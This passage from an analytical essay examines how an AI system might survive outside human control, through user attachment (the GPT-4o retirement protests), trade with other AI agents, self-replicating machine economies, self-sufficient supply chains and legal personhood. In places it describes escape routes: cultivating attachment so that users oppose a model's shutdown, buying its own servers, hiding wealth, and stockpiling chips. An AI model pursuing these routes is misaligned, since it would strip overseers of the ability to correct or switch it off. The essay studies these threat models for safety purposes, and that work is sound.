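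OpenAI also said it was retiring GPT-4o because it had used the protesters' feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise. In ecological terms, controlled competitors moved into GPT-4o's niche by copying the trait that had created it. The second protest shows that the copies didn't satisfy everyone, but they were apparently good enough to keep most customers.

An independent system could manage with far fewer supporters than a large company wants. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million daily users and 0.1% of them, or 100,000 people, are devoted to one model. If a tenth of those people paid $20 a month, they would provide about $6,600 a day, enough to rent 11 of the eight-chip servers in the earlier budget. (The 0.1% may also understate how popular GPT-4o was, since only paying users could choose it in the app.)

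But the supporters would need a copy of the model, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's weights. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of them tried to make their own versions. Whoever runs such a version can direct it and switch it off, so it is a controlled system even if its owner is fond of it.

OpenAI controlled GPT-4o throughout. In April 2025 the company reversed an update that had made the model flatter its users, and from September it could pass sensitive conversations to another model, whichever model the user had chosen. Attachment could support an unconstrained system only if its supporters also gave up their own power over it, which some might do if they came to see switching it off as killing a friend.

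*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to do this, but a model can have this effect without trying, just as an animal can change its surroundings through a by-product of what it does. A system that understood the effect could encourage it deliberately, even while still under control.

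### Trade among AI systems

A system that people won't deal with might find customers among other AI systems. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of what economists know about such trade, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect AI agents to compare prices and buy things on people's behalf. They stress that people can't tell an agent all their preferences in advance. Someone who would never knowingly hire an uncontrolled system may not think to forbid it, and their agent may accept the lowest price. A seller might also manipulate the agent's choices.

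An unconstrained system could therefore earn human money without any human choosing to pay it. It could also be unconstrained from the start, unlike systems that gain a place because people depend on them or become attached to them. But this works only until the agents' owners notice and change the agents' instructions.

Trade usually relies on courts, and a system with no legal standing can't use them. Programs that can read each other's code may have a substitute. Suppose two programs each do best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If each reads the other's code before acting, both can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat". Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other would then cheat. Hadfield and Koh credit this result to the computer scientist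 Moshe Tennenholtz.

Checking a trading partner's code is much harder with present AI systems, because a trader can't tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of numbers. The trader would also need proof that the code it had read was the code its partner was running. Relying on reputation requires less, but the agents might erase or falsify the records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records, though it can survive among players with shorter lives. A system that aims to last may therefore be unable to rely on reputation.

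AI sellers may also compete less fiercely than the sceptics assume. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In the earlier example, the system that broke even at 10 cents a job failed when a rival that broke even at 8 cents drove the price down. Both could have survived if they had shared the market equally at 12 cents. But the rival could nearly double its profit by charging slightly less than 12 cents and taking all the business. If the other system then cut its price to 10 cents, the rival could undercut it again and still earn about as much as it had from sharing. The sharing would therefore probably last only if the rival lacked the chips to serve everyone.

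### Whether an AI economy needs people

Even if AI systems wanted nothing from people, as in Cai and colleagues' no-trade result, they could still buy from one another, but this would not cover their costs as a group. Suppose two systems each owe $100 a day for electricity and chips, and each pays the other $1,000 a day for advice. The payments cancel out, and together the systems still owe outside suppliers $200 a day. Trading with each other lets them specialise, which may reduce the $200, but they would still have to sell something to outsiders, take what they need or make it themselves.

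An AI economy needs human customers only as long as it has to buy something from people. If machines produced their own electricity and hardware, they could go on producing for each other indefinitely.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how a market might arrive there without anyone intending it. In their model, firms own machines that use electricity to make more machines and goods for people. The software in each machine decides the split and copies itself into every machine it makes. The supply of electricity is fixed.

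Suppose each machine can make three units of output in its lifetime. Under the software that serves people best, it makes one replacement machine and two units of consumer goods. An error then produces software under which each machine makes 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the number of faulty machines grows by 10% relative to the others in each generation. Starting from one machine in 10,000, they make up half of the total after about 97 generations. Software that makes still more machines can then displace them. As the number of machines grows, each gets less electricity, until it can make its own replacement but nothing for people.

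With perfect information, buyers pay less for machines that make too many copies, so firms give those machines less electricity and they die out. But Ely and Szentes prove that if information is at all imperfect, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines.

Software that makes a few extra machines can spread because small errors are hard to see. Suppose making an extra x machines raises the software's growth by x but lowers it by 5x², because buyers sometimes detect the extra machines. If x is 0.5, the software gains 0.5 and loses 1.25, so it dies out. If x is 0.1, it gains 0.1 and loses only 0.05, so it spreads. If buyers become ten times as good at detection, the loss rises to 50x². Software with an x of 0.1 then dies out, but software with an x of 0.01 still spreads.

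Better detection does slow the spread a lot. When x is 0.01, the faulty software gains only 0.5% a generation and takes about 1,850 generations to spread from one machine in 10,000 to half of them. Ely and Szentes also assume that nobody can rewrite the software, although a developer who noticed the drift could correct it long before then.

The final outcome also depends on people behaving oddly. The model fixes the supply of electricity whatever the price, so people supply all of it even though they get nothing for it. Real owners would surely keep some to heat their homes. People in the model still own the electricity and can unplug the machines, so the machines are not unconstrained. The result shows that markets alone might fail to keep production useful to people, not that people would be unable to step in.

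### Self-sufficiency

People would find it much harder to step in if machines owned the power stations. A self-sufficient system needs energy, a way of making chips, and robots to build and repair everything, including the robots. It also has to replace its equipment at least as fast as it wears out. If robots last five years, a workforce that builds new robots equal to 15% of its number each year makes only 0.75 replacements per robot and shrinks, while one that builds 25% makes 1.25 and grows.

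Energy is probably the easiest part. A solar farm can run for long periods with little attention, though people still replace its failed electronics and repair its cables. Robots are harder. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run factories for weeks at a time without staff, with robots building other robots, but the parts and materials come from outside suppliers, which employ people.

Chips are the hardest thing for such a system to make on its own. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine has roughly 100,000 parts from a large network of specialised suppliers. Chip factories also need extremely pure chemicals, as well as engineers to maintain the equipment. A system that could make 99% of the parts for one of these machines would still have to buy about a thousand, and lacking even one could stop production.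 Existing supply chains are therefore a long way from running without people. It is much less clear how fast a superintelligent system could change that, since it might design simpler chips that need fewer suppliers.

A system could last for decades without making chips if it had enough of them to begin with. Suppose it needs 100 chips to run, has 10,000 and loses a tenth of those it has left each year. It would have enough for about 44 years, provided it could keep the power on. It would fall far behind newer systems, but that wouldn't matter unless they competed for its site or chips.

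Few people have a motive to build such a system. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to act for human owners. They think systems designed to secure their own survival are unlikely to predominate, because they are risky and have limited economic use. This is a good argument about what companies will deliberately design, but a system can have a niche without predominating. Companies can also save wages by automating mines, factories and power stations one at a time, and could build most of a self-sufficient economy this way without intending to.

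An economy that runs without workers would start under its owners' control and could stay there, since its factories could still have off switches. An unconstrained AI system would have to take over that economy or build its own. Building one would be difficult to hide, because mines and chip factories are large and take years to finish. Before they were finished, people could stop the project by refusing to sell it parts, but afterwards they would have to use force.

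### Legal standing

People could also create a niche for AI systems by law. Hadfield and Koh note that people and companies have registered legal identities, which let others sue them, and that AI agents have no equivalent. They discuss two ways to provide one. A government could require each agent to be registered under a person or company that is responsible for what it does. A system without an owner then couldn't do business legally. Or the government could treat an AI system as a legal person, like a company, with assets in its own name that a court could seize.

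Legal personhood would remove most of the barriers an ownerless system faces in making contracts and opening bank accounts. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems such rights as a way to protect people, since a system that profits from trade has more to lose by attacking its trading partners.

Legal penalties deter a system more when a court can take more from it. Suppose a system could gain $5 million by fraud, with a 50% chance of being caught. If caught, it would keep the $5 million but forfeit everything else it owns in its own name. A system with $2 million would expect to lose $1 million, so it would gain by cheating, while one with $20 million would expect to lose $10 million and do better by staying honest. So the threat works best on a rich system, unless it has hidden its wealth or moved it abroad. But a rich system can also buy more chips, hire lobbyists and pay for better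 defences, which could eventually put it beyond the reach of the courts.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) objects more broadly that AI systems with rights might operate, adapt and evolve outside human control. Even without a right to stay switched on, a system with a right to own property could escape human control by buying its own servers. Kulveit and colleagues likewise mention that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. People might also find the rights hard to withdraw, since a system that expected to lose its property would have a reason to act first.

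If a system makes a thousand copies of itself, the law also has to decide whether they are one person or a thousand. If they are one person, a single faulty copy could bankrupt the rest. If they are separate, a system could put a risky venture in a copy that owned almost nothing and let that copy go bankrupt if the venture failed. Companies already do something similar with subsidiaries, and courts have some experience dealing with it.

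A system with legal rights could do without an owner from the start, but a government able to seize its money and switch off its servers could still stop it, as it can stop a company. The system would have a niche created by law, and it would answer to the courts instead of an owner. It would become unconstrained only if the courts could no longer enforce their judgments against it.
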